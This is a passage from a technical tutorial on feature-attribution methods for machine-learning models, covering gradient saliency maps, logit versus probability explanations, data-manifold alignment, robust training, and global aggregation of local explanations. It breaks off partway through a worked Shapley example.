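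| LIME without bins | x plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients from zero | x times a random number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | x times a number just below 1 | Slopes |
| LIME on ones and zeros | x with random features set to zero, exponential weights | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values | x with random features set to zero, Shapley weights | Outputs |
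| Occlusion | x with one feature singled out at a time | Outputs |

For a linear model, the first three methods return the weights, and the others return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. In the credit example, with wages of 40 and savings of 35, the first group gives 1.67 and 0.67, and the second gives 66.7 and 23.3. Han and colleagues count only the weights as recovering the model, and they recommend the first three methods for continuous data. The products are still a sensible measure of how much each feature contributes to this customer's score, which is 66.7 for wages.

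Their no-free-lunch theorem applies when the model f is not linear. However well a linear explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least the distance between f and the closest linear model. The proof finds a point where the explanation fits badly and builds a neighbourhood that contains it. That neighbourhood may be far from any realistic input, so the theorem doesn't show that all explanations are equally good. It shows that no single explanation is best for every purpose, but there can be a best one for a stated neighbourhood and loss.

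Which explanation method does best on a benchmark can depend on how the benchmark alters the features. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 national statistics and explained 100 of its predictions. They then altered the features that each method had ranked lowest, to see how little the output changed. The methods that use zeros or scale x towards zero did best when those features were set to zero, but SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when Gaussian noise was added.

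Two methods that disagree about a prediction may thus both be right, because they measure different things. For a₁² · a₂ at (1, 1), the plain gradient ranks the first feature higher, SmoothGrad with unit noise gives a tie, and integrated gradients from (2, 0) gives the first feature a negative attribution. It is better to choose a method based on the comparison that matters than to take a vote among them. Averaging gradients over a narrow neighbourhood, with noise like the measurement error, suits the study of small errors, while expected gradients over typical customers suit a comparison with those customers. Some disagreements are only sampling noise, though, and rerunning each method with more samples will show whether they persist.

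## What a gradient inherits from the training distribution

The plain gradient uses no reference data, so a dataset can affect it only through training. Training constrains the model's outputs at inputs like those in the training set, but the gradient also depends on how the output changes along directions in which the training data never vary.

Suppose a model learns to report a room's temperature from two thermometers that agree in every training example, so x₁ = x₂. A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is right every time if its weights sum to 1. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂).

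| Gradient | Part along the data | Part across the data | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (5, −4) | (0.5, 0.5) | (4.5, −4.5) | 1 | 5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |

The training data determine only the gradient's component along the line x₁ = x₂, so the perpendicular component can be any multiple of (1, −1). All four gradients are faithful to their models. For example, the third model would output 5 if the second thermometer failed and read 0. But testing the four models on data like the training data can't distinguish them.

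The training procedure determines the difference between the two weights. Because the two features are equal in every example, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference keeps its starting value. Training from (0, 0) therefore ends at (0.5, 0.5), while training from (3, −1) ends at (2.5, −1.5). A small penalty on the squared weights, known as weight decay, removes this difference and leads to roughly (0.5, 0.5) from any starting point.

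Other training procedures select other fits. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) reviews results on a simple two-layer network that computes a linear function. Gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights when the starting values are tiny, and the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights when they are very large. If the training data satisfied x₁ = 2x₂ and the target were x₁, the weights would be (1, 0) in the first case and (0.8, 0.4) in the second. The saliency map would show one active feature in the first case and two in the second, even though the data and predictions would be the same.

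In deep networks, the initial weights seem to have less effect on the gradients. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) compared gradients before and after training on four image benchmarks. The two sets were uncorrelated, and the gradients after training were at least ten times larger.

Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that in principle a gradient need not be informative unless training enforces it. They think gradient descent does this implicitly, but warn that the effect quickly breaks down if someone manipulates the model after training. Suppose a lender is not allowed to use the second feature. The lender could replace the model (0, 1) with (1, 0) and present a saliency map that gives the second feature no weight, without changing any decision about a real applicant.

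### Adding a function to every logit

Classifiers have a further ambiguity that would remain even if the training data covered every possible input. A network usually computes one unrestricted number per class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged at every input, because the factor exp(g(x)) appears in the softmax numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Each logit's gradient, however, changes by ∇g, and g can be any function.

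For example, suppose class A has the logit x₁ and class B has the logit 0. The probability of A depends only on x₁, and the gradient of A's logit is (1, 0). Adding g = 3x₂ − x₁ to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes that gradient to (0, 3). The map for class A then highlights only x₂, which has no effect on the classification.

This matters because many saliency methods, including the original gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues, explain logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer. The paper altered an image network by adding the same term to every logit, one that depended on a corner of the final pooling layer. This strongly distorted the heatmaps for the logits but didn't change the probabilities or their heatmaps.

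### Logits as a model of the inputs

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that in ordinary networks they often trace the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret look for the answer in a different reading of the logits. They define a joint density over inputs and classes,

p(x, y = i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the total equal 1. Bayes' rule then gives back the softmax probabilities, so every softmax classifier contains an implicit model of what its inputs look like. If the classes are equally common, the density of inputs within class i is proportional to exp(fᵢ(x)), and therefore

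∇ log p(x | y = i) = ∇fᵢ(x)

The constant Z drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on x. On this reading, a logit gradient shows which changes would make the input more typical of the class. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies every class's density by exp(g(x)). This changes how common the input is assumed to be, but not its class probabilities. Ordinary classification training depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't directly constrain g.

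A change to an input can make it less typical of a class but more likely to belong to it. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, and two equally common classes follow bell curves of variance 1 centred on −1 and +1. The logits x and −x give the correct probabilities, and so do the true log-densities, −(x − 1)²/2 and −(x + 1)²/2, because the difference between the two logits is 2x in both cases. At x = 3, the gradient of the logit for the class centred on +1 is 1 with the first pair and −2 with the second. The −2 correctly describes the density, which falls as x moves further from the centre of the class. But it has the wrong sign as an explanation of the classification, because raising x makes that class more probable.

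Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that gradient maps look meaningful when the implicit density is close to the true one. To test this they needed to control the match during training. Score matching does that by bringing the gradient of the model's log-density closer to the gradient of the true one. The true density is unknown, but integration by parts turns the objective into one that contains only the model:

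E[trace(∇² log p(x)) + ½ · |∇ log p(x)|²]

The trace is the sum of the second derivatives, which takes a lot of compute for images, so they approximated it by the average change in the logit when they added small random noise to the input. They also penalised very large values of the trace, because otherwise the model learns a density with an infinitely sharp spike at each training image and training collapses.

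They trained four versions of the 18-layer network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was trained with the ordinary loss, the second with score matching, the third with a penalty on the size of the gradient, and the fourth with the reverse of score matching, which pushes the trace up and so should make the density worse. To check the densities, they started from random images, changed them step by step to raise a class's logit, and tested whether a separately trained classifier could recognise the results.

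| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The saliency maps followed the same pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's average value and measured the network's remaining accuracy. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks kept the most accuracy and the reversed one kept the least. Networks trained in these ways may simply tolerate altered images better, so Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test with the ordinary network as the only classifier, using the other three networks' maps to choose which pixels to replace. The ordinary network stayed more accurate with maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks than with its own.

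That last result is awkward support for the hypothesis. If another network's map predicts a classifier's behaviour better than the classifier's own, much of what the map contains is information about the photographs, which all the networks share. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the density from that of plain smoothness, since penalizing gradient size produced better images than score matching and reduced accuracy much less. The ordinary network's implicit density was poor, assigning higher values to noisy images than to real ones. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that ordinary maps have structure because this density accidentally matches the true one to some degree. That may still be right, but they leave open why ordinary training should produce such a match.

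### Explaining probabilities instead

Their advice is to avoid logit gradients. The gradient of a probability doesn't have the same defect:

∇pᵢ = pᵢ · (∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ)

Adding ∇g to every logit gradient doesn't change the gradient of a class probability, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the ∇g terms cancel. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log pᵢ, is unchanged for the same reason. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives a matching formula for Grad-CAM. Before Grad-CAM's final step, the heatmap for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes, so regions that also raise another class's logit have less influence.

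Whether one uses the probability or its logarithm makes little difference. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) reports that, with few exceptions, preliminary tests of both showed no noticeable change. For a plain gradient, the two maps must have the same pattern, because ∇ log pᵢ = ∇pᵢ / pᵢ, which divides the whole map by one number.

Probabilities have drawbacks. With two classes, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference in logits. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the probability is almost flat when the prediction is confident. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random variation from training can then dominate the loss gradient. They also show that adding a small, high-frequency wave, ε · sin(mx), can change the loss gradient greatly while hardly changing the loss. With ε = 0.001 and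 m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope changes by as much as 10. This manipulation is much weaker than the one with logits, because averaging over nearby points, as SmoothGrad does, removes such a wave but would leave a shift such as 3x₂ − x₁ unchanged.

The measured evidence is mixed. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants features in images and found that the results of gradient methods differed considerably between logits and probabilities, with logits locating the relevant region better. A gradient that partly describes what the inputs look like could well be good at finding objects. The probability or the difference between two logits is the safer quantity for explaining why a classifier chose one class over another.

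None of this resolves the thermometer example. If w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is the difference between two logits, the weights (1, 0) and (5, −4) give the same probabilities on all the data, because x₁ = x₂ there, but they have different probability gradients.

### Gradients along the data

Photographs, like the thermometer readings, fill only a small part of the space of possible values. Many researchers picture them as lying near a curved surface in pixel space, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the space itself. The tangent space at an image contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and stay on that surface. For the thermometers, the manifold is the line x₁ = x₂ and its tangent direction is (1, 1).

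*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that explanations are more structured and explanatory the more they lie in the tangent space. The paper measures this by dividing the length of an explanation's projection onto the tangent space by the explanation's full length. For the thermometers, this fraction is 1 for the gradient (0.5, 0.5), 0.71 for (1, 0) and 0.11 for (5, −4). A random vector scores about √(k/d) if the manifold has k dimensions and the image has d pixel values.

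Computing the fraction requires knowing the manifold, so Bordt and colleagues trained an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short code and then reconstructs the image with a decoder. For simple images, they generated a new dataset by decoding random codes, so the decoder's derivatives gave the exact tangent space. For photographs and medical images, they used reconstructions of the originals. They tested six datasets: handwritten digits at two sizes, handwritten letters and digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs, chest X-rays for pneumonia, and retinal images for diabetic eye disease.

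Raw gradients beat the random level on all six datasets. The X-ray result deserves some caution, because the appendix gives a random level of 0.20, while the stated dimensions give 0.35. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input scored higher than the raw gradient on every dataset, and SmoothGrad did so on all but the small digits. On the small digits, the random level was 0.1, the raw gradient scored 0.31 and the product scored 0.40. These scores are ratios of lengths, so a score of 0.31 means that only about 10% of the gradient's squared length lies in the tangent space. Part of the product's advantage may not come from the model, because multiplying by the input sets the map to zero on the black background, where images of digits hardly vary.

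In a user study, participants compared pairs of unlabelled maps. They judged that the product highlighted the object better than the raw gradient in 217 of 300 comparisons, and that the raw gradient did better in 36. When both maps were of the same digit, the map with the larger tangent fraction looked more structured to them in 315 of 600 comparisons, and the other map did in 143. Participants judged only the maps' appearance, and were neither asked nor able to judge whether a map was faithful to the classifier.

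Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that lying in the tangent space is not enough for a vector to explain a model. A random tangent vector looks structured but has no connection with the model. If every picture contains a second, irrelevant object, the tangent space includes changes to that object too. On the small digits, the tangent space alone beat every explanation method in a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels and retrains the classifier, although it contains no information about the classifier being explained.

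Bordt and colleagues regard alignment between the gradient and the data's tangent space as necessary for a good explanation, but their own theorem gives a reason to doubt this. In the theorem, the data lie on a closed curve that runs parallel to the first coordinate axis for half its length and perpendicular to it for the rest, and the label is the sign of x₁. A network that classifies every point correctly has the same gradient everywhere, a multiple of (1, 0, …, 0), which lies in the tangent space at almost half the points and is perpendicular to it at almost half. They correctly conclude that good accuracy doesn't guarantee alignment. But this gradient points along x₁, the only feature the classifier uses, even at the points where it fails the alignment criterion.

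The hypothesis is closely linked to the implicit density. If the data are spread evenly in a thin band around the manifold, the true log-density changes only along the manifold, so a logit gradient that matches it lies in the tangent space. But if the density falls off with distance from the manifold, the gradient at a slightly noisy image mostly points back towards the manifold, whatever the class. Bordt and colleagues therefore suggest matching log(p(x | y) / p(x)) instead. By Bayes' rule, this is the log-probability of the class plus a constant, so the correction amounts to explaining probabilities. It also fixes the sign in the bell-curve example.

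### Why robust training changes the maps

Adversarial training trains a model on inputs altered slightly to increase the loss. On the small digits, it raised the tangent fraction of the raw gradient from 0.31 to 0.68, and Bordt and colleagues found an improvement on every dataset where they tried it. They also found that during ordinary training the fraction started at the random level, rose quickly, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Some alignment appeared even with random labels, so part of it comes from the images alone.

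The thermometer example shows why robustness should help. All the models output 1 at the input (1, 1). With the weights (0.5, 0.5), an attacker who wants to lower the output to 0 must move the input at least 1.41, to (0, 0), which is also a realistic input. With the weights (5, −4), moving 0.16 to about (0.88, 1.10) is enough, and the two readings there disagree. Training against such attacks therefore penalises the part of the gradient perpendicular to the directions in which the data vary.

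Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, made the same conjecture in terms of decision boundaries that tilt along directions in which the data vary little. In a two-dimensional simulation, adversarial training removed the tilt. On three image datasets, attacks on adversarially trained networks produced images closer to an estimated data manifold. On CIFAR-10, however, the networks with more informative gradients were mostly less accurate.

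Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, gave the idea a general form. They call a model off-manifold robust if noise perpendicular to the manifold accounts for only a small share of its response to noise in all directions. For a small noise vector u with variance σ² in each direction, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f · u, and its average square is σ²|∇f|². If u is restricted to the perpendicular directions, only the perpendicular part of the gradient counts. Hence

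response to perpendicular noise / response to all noise = |perpendicular part of ∇f|² / |∇f|²

For small noise, a model is thus robust off the manifold exactly when its gradients lie along the manifold. The ratio is 0 for the weights (0.5, 0.5), 0.5 for (1, 0) and 0.99 for (5, −4).

Robust training penalises the gradient equally in every direction, yet it favours directions along the data manifold. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the classification loss causes this preference, because reducing the gradient along the manifold makes the labels harder to fit, while reducing it across the manifold does not worsen the fit on real data. They support this with experiments and an exact argument for linear models, but have no proof for deep networks.

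An ideal classifier's gradient lies on the signal manifold, which is narrower than the data manifold because it contains only the parts of the input that carry information about the class. In a set of animal photographs with varied backgrounds, for example, changing the background keeps an image on the data manifold, but an ideal classifier's gradient would be zero in the background because it carries no information about the animal. Where backgrounds do correlate with the label, they are part of the signal, and even an ideal classifier's map will include them, much as LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier included "Posting".

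Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robustness penalties at increasing strengths, using ten random seeds. With little or no penalty, the networks responded more to noise across the data manifold than along it. A moderate penalty reduced the response across the manifold and left the response along it roughly constant. A strong penalty reduced both, and accuracy dropped steeply. At intermediate levels of robustness, the gradients looked most like those of a diffusion model, a type of image generator that estimates the slope of the data's log-density. In a separate test, the researchers added an irrelevant letter "A" to images of digits. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training widened the gap considerably.

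The paper acknowledges that the comparison with a diffusion model is only a proxy. The diffusion model's slope describes what would make the whole picture more typical, including the background, whereas under the paper's theory the classifier's gradient should leave out uninformative backgrounds. A match shows that gradients resemble the data, which isn't quite the same as showing what the classifier uses.

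Later work has adopted this account. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find realistic alterations of an image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) adds evidence by sampling from the set of images that a network matches to a concept. For the image-and-text model CLIP, the samples look like noise to a person, even for "a photo of a bedroom". These sets have lower dimension in more robust networks. The results fit the view that ordinary networks are largely unconstrained away from real images.

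*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites the logit argument as a reason to steer an image generator with a robust classifier's gradients. But robust training doesn't remove that ambiguity, because attacks follow the gradient of the loss, and adding g to every logit doesn't change the loss. A robust classifier's logit gradients are therefore in principle as arbitrary as any other classifier's, although its probability gradients are better behaved.

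Robust training also produces a different model, so the clearer maps explain that model's decisions rather than those of an ordinary network already in use.

### The learning rate

Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that standard training may contain a hidden penalty on gradients. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, study a related effect of the learning rate, the size of the steps in gradient descent. Large steps overshoot sharp minima of the loss, so training tends to reach parameters around which the loss is flat. Under certain assumptions, the loss is then also flatter with respect to the input, and the gradient changes less from one input to the next. The proof assumes that training is close to convergence, that the loss is smooth, and that a ratio involving the network's weights and activations doesn't fall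 as the learning rate rises.

Mehrpanah and colleagues measured sensitivity as the largest change in a map's direction that a small change to the input could cause, with a penalty if the output also changed. The scale runs from 0 to about 2. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet50) and a transformer (ViT-B/16) from scratch on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
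|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Explicit penalty on gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Smoother units swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

A larger learning rate did about as well as the explicit penalty, which took roughly four times as long to train. The ResNet's baseline sensitivity varied a lot (a reported spread of 0.5), and the transformer had much less room to improve. In the last row, swapping the ResNet's units after training made its maps perfectly stable but reduced its accuracy to chance, so a good score on this measure can be misleading.

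These maps explain log-probabilities, so the logit ambiguity doesn't affect them. The benefit doesn't extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights, which record how strongly each part of the input draws on the others. With standard softmax attention, larger learning rates concentrated the weights on fewer parts and made those maps more sensitive. Mehrpanah and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on full ImageNet or on pretrained transformers, and they measured stability, not whether the gradients lie along the data. Still, two teams with the same data and architecture could get saliency maps that differ greatly in stability because they chose different learning rates.

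## Pooling local explanations into a global one

To describe a model as a whole, analysts usually compute a local explanation for every row of a dataset and average the results:

Gⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢ · s(φⱼ(xᵢ))

Here φⱼ(xᵢ) is the local score of feature j at the i-th input, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The function s leaves the score unchanged, takes its absolute value, or squares it. Someone has to choose the dataset that the inputs xᵢ come from.

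### Choices behind a pooled score

In *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers who use explanation software. At some point in their work, all ten relied on the same default, the mean absolute score over the training data.

Pooling uses absolute values because signed scores can cancel. For a linear model, a feature's Shapley values average to zero over their own reference data because they are proportional to the feature's deviations from its mean. LIME's default coefficients for tabular data can cancel too. With the model f(x) = x and bin means of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the coefficients in the four bins are −4, −1.33, 1.33 and 4. Each bin holds a quarter of the training rows, so the signed average is 0. The average absolute coefficient is 2.67, and the mean gradient is 1.

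Taking absolute values, however, makes sampling noise look like importance. Suppose a model outputs +1 and −1 about equally often and ignores a certain yes-or-no column. With 5,000 perturbed samples, LIME's coefficient for that column has a standard error of about 0.03, so its mean absolute value is about 0.02. Explaining more rows doesn't reduce this figure, but drawing more samples per row does.

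The local score can itself give some cases more weight than others. A class probability barely changes with the input where the prediction is confident, so if the logit gradients are equally large, one case at p = 0.5 counts as much as about 250 cases at p = 0.999. An average of probability gradients therefore mostly describes borderline cases.

The size of a gradient also depends on the feature's units. The gradient per pound of wages is a thousandth of the gradient per thousand pounds. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's standard deviation removes the units, but makes the result depend on the dataset used to compute the standard deviation. Mean absolute Shapley values already include a similar factor. For a linear model, they equal the size of the weight times the feature's average distance from its mean, so a feature that never varies in the reference data scores zero however large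 its weight.

The right dataset depends on the question. Training data is suited to finding accidental patterns the model has learned, recent data to questions about the people it now affects, and a subgroup's data to questions about that subgroup.

Even on a fixed dataset, the ranking of features can depend on how their local scores are summarized. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains had a higher mean absolute Shapley value than weekly working hours (0.73 versus 0.43), but were among the three most important features for fewer people (20% versus 34%). Capital losses ranked eighth by the mean but second by the difference between the highest and lowest scores, because a few people had extreme losses.

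Okeson and colleagues then showed seven of the developers four rankings of the same model. As intended, the developers became less sure of what the model had learned, and some used the disagreements between rankings to look for errors. One found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, probably because values were missing or mistyped. The developers also doubted that they would have time for such comparisons in their jobs.

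### The mean gradient and the density

Integration by parts makes the role of the data distribution explicit. If the inputs have density p, then

E[∇f(X)] = ∫ p(x) ∇f(x) dx = −∫ f(x) ∇p(x) dx = −E[f(X) ∇ log p(X)]

The last step uses ∇p = p · ∇ log p. The middle step requires the product f · p to vanish at the edge of the support, or at infinity if the support has no edge. This condition fails when f(x) = x and p is uniform between 0 and 1. The mean gradient is then 1, but the right side is 0 because log p is flat inside the interval. The difference is the boundary term, f(1)p(1) − f(0)p(0) = 1.

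The right side contains the model's outputs and the slope of the log-density, but no gradient of the model. For normally distributed inputs with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, −∇ log p(x) equals Σ⁻¹(x − μ), and the identity becomes

E[∇f(X)] = Σ⁻¹ cov(X, f(X))

Stein's lemma applies here too, with the population distribution in place of SmoothGrad's noise. The mean gradient then equals the slopes from a linear regression of the model's outputs on the features over the whole population.

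The identity doesn't apply to the two thermometers that always agree, because data on a line have no density in the plane. If the thermometers differ by tiny random errors, the identity holds, but log p is extremely steep across the line. Two models with slightly different outputs can then have very different mean gradients.

The gradient of f(x) = x² is 2x, so the mean gradient is twice the mean of the inputs. For normally distributed inputs with mean 1 and variance 1, the mean gradient is 2. The identity gives the same answer, since E[X²(X − 1)] = 4 − 2 = 2.

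| Pooled score for f(x) = x² | Inputs centred on 0 | Inputs centred on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient | 0 | 2 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 1.60 | 2.33 |
| Mean squared gradient | 4 | 8 |

The zero is misleading as a measure of importance, since x is the model's only feature. It does correctly measure how much the average output changes if every input rises slightly. For inputs centred on 0, the output rises on one side and falls on the other, and these changes cancel. All three scores increase when the population moves, although the model stays the same.

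### A model that treats two groups differently

Suppose a model outputs x₁ for members of group A and x₂ for members of group B. Its gradient with respect to (x₁, x₂) is (1, 0) in group A and (0, 1) in group B.

| Reference data | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% group A, 10% group B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Half and half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group A only | 1 | 0 |
| Group B only | 0 | 1 |

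The importances here are mean gradients, and averaging the gradients' absolute values or squares instead gives the same numbers. An analyst with only the 90/10 sample can get the balanced result by multiplying each A member's weight by 5/9 and each B member's by 5.

Normalisation can matter as much as the sample. If the model outputs 9x₂ for group B, the 90/10 sample gives both features a mean gradient of 0.9. Rescaling each person's explanation to add up to 1 before averaging brings the means back to 0.9 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. The unscaled means reflect the size of the effects, while the rescaled means reflect how many people each feature matters to.

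The average hides the fact that nobody's output depends on both features. A model that computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ for everyone has the same mean gradient as the two-group model on the 90/10 sample. The average gradient outer product separates them. It is the matrix

M = E[∇f(X) ∇f(X)ᵀ]

whose entry in row j and column k is the average product of the slopes for features j and k. The diagonal contains the mean squared gradients. For the two-group model on the 90/10 sample, the diagonal entries are 0.9 and 0.1 and the others are zero, because no one has a nonzero slope for both features. For the single formula, the diagonal entries are 0.81 and 0.01 and the others are 0.09.

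The eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the output changes most on average. M has one nonzero eigenvalue for the single formula and two for the two-group model. M depends on the sample as much as the mean does, and with balanced groups both of its diagonal entries are 0.5.

Hill, Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport*, measure how much explanations vary over a dataset. Their score is the distance between the distribution of explanations and a uniform distribution over a ball, and it is highest when every input gets the same explanation. On CIFAR-10 photographs, SmoothGrad's score rose as its noise increased, because averaging over a wider area around each input makes explanations more alike. They suggest preferring the method with the higher score when two are equally faithful. For the two-group model, though,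 a method that gave every input the same explanation would hide the most important fact, that the model treats the two groups differently.

### Submodular pick

An average isn't the only way to summarise local explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing people a few well-chosen examples, using a procedure called submodular pick:

1. Run LIME on every document in a dataset. Put the absolute weights in a table W with one row per document and one column per word.
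2. Give each word j the importance Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), the square root of its column total.
3. Define the coverage of a set of documents as the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations. A word counts once, however often it appears.
4. Pick the document with the greatest coverage, then repeatedly add the one that increases coverage most, until the set is as large as the reader has patience for.

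Suppose the explanations of documents 1 and 2 both contain the words *refund* and *broken*, document 3 has only *refund*, and document 4 has only *gift*. If every weight is 1, the importances of *refund*, *broken* and *gift* are √3 = 1.73, √2 = 1.41 and 1. Documents 1 and 2 tie for the highest total importance, 3.15, and document 1 is picked first. Documents 2 and 3 would then add no new words, so the second pick is document 4. With 15 more copies of document 4 in the dataset, the importance of *gift* would be √16 = 4, and document 4 would be picked first.

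Finding the best set is computationally hard, but the greedy procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage. This guarantee holds whatever importances are used, so it doesn't show that the chosen documents represent the model well. Images need a different importance formula because a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in another, and Ribeiro and colleagues left that problem open.

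People recruited online tested the procedure by choosing between two versions of the atheism and Christianity classifier. One was trained on the original messages and the other on a version with many of the accidental clues removed. The first was more accurate on held-out newsgroup messages (94.0% to 88.6%) but less accurate on separately collected web pages (57.3% to 69.0%). The held-out messages came from the same source as the training messages and shared their accidental clues, so the worse classifier scored higher on them. Each participant saw explanations of six documents, which made those clues visible. Most chose the better classifier, and they did so considerably more often when the documents were selected by submodular pick than when they were selected at random.

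### Frequent words and rare words

van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, object to the importance formula in the second step. Taking the square root doesn't change the order of the words, so the formula ranks them by total weight. If "the" has a weight of 0.02 in each of 200 documents, its total is 4. If "refund" has a weight of 0.5 in two documents, its total is only 1. Weights from different documents may not be comparable either, because they depend on the length of the explanation and the size of the predicted probability.

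They propose two alternatives. The first divides the total by the number of documents in which the word has a nonzero weight. This gives "the" 0.02 and "refund" 0.5. The second keeps the original importance but reduces it for words whose importance is spread over many classes:

Iⱼ · (1 − (Hⱼ − H_min)/(H_max − H_min)), where Hⱼ = −Σ_c p_cj log p_cj

Here p_cj is class c's share of word j's importance, and Hⱼ is the entropy of these shares, which is zero if one class has all the importance. The word whose importance is spread most evenly across the classes gets a score of zero.

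To compare the rankings, van der Linden and colleagues removed each document's highest-ranked words and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They tested a small recurrent network that classified 3,000 review sentences as positive or negative, and a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup messages into 20 topics. On both tasks, LIME's importance did only slightly better than a random order, and no better for the first few words. The plain average and the entropy version both did clearly better than LIME's importance, with the average slightly ahead on the reviews and the entropy version ahead on the newsgroup messages. These networks are old and small, but the bias towards frequent words comes from summing the local explanations and would affect any classifier.

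This is compatible with the results for submodular pick. Van der Linden and colleagues tested the importances as a ranking of words, while submodular pick uses them to choose documents, and a reader can ignore "the" in an explanation. The entropy version also has a weakness, because a word such as "not" would lose most of its score if it mattered to both positive and negative reviews.

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, point out that averages err in the other direction. They use Anchors, a method that looks for words whose presence is enough to keep the prediction stable while the rest of the text changes. A word that occurs once, and is an anchor that once, gets the highest possible average. Their alternative compares a word's share of all anchors, a, with its share of all other word occurrences, b:

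score = a/α − (1/α − 1) · b

The parameter α is the assumed probability that an anchor is genuine. With α = 0.5, a word that makes up 5% of anchors and 8% of other occurrences scores 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02. A word that makes up 2% of anchors and 0.1% of other occurrences scores 0.04 − 0.001 = 0.039, so it ranks higher even though it is an anchor less often.

Another option is to count the inputs that the explanations describe instead of the words in those inputs. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) gives each local surrogate a radius and counts a data point as covered if it lies within the radius of at least one chosen surrogate. An optimisation program then chooses the set of surrogates that covers the most points, provided that each surrogate agrees with the model on a minimum share of the points it covers. On medical data with several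 classes, the chosen surrogates reached 90% agreement with the model while covering 40–50% of the points. Single global surrogates covered every point but agreed with the model only 70% of the time.

### Discarding features with low scores

Scientists often use pooled Shapley values to decide which features to drop. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can lead them to drop a feature the model depends on, even with exact values and unlimited data. They construct a model with two features and data on a ring. The first feature's Shapley value is zero at every point of the ring, yet the output there depends on it.

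A version with four data points can be checked by hand. Let the data be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), equally often, and let

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · (1 − 4x₂²)

When x₂ is 0, the output is x₁, so the model plainly uses the first feature. With two features, the Shapley value of x₁ is the average of two comparisons. At (1, 0) these are:

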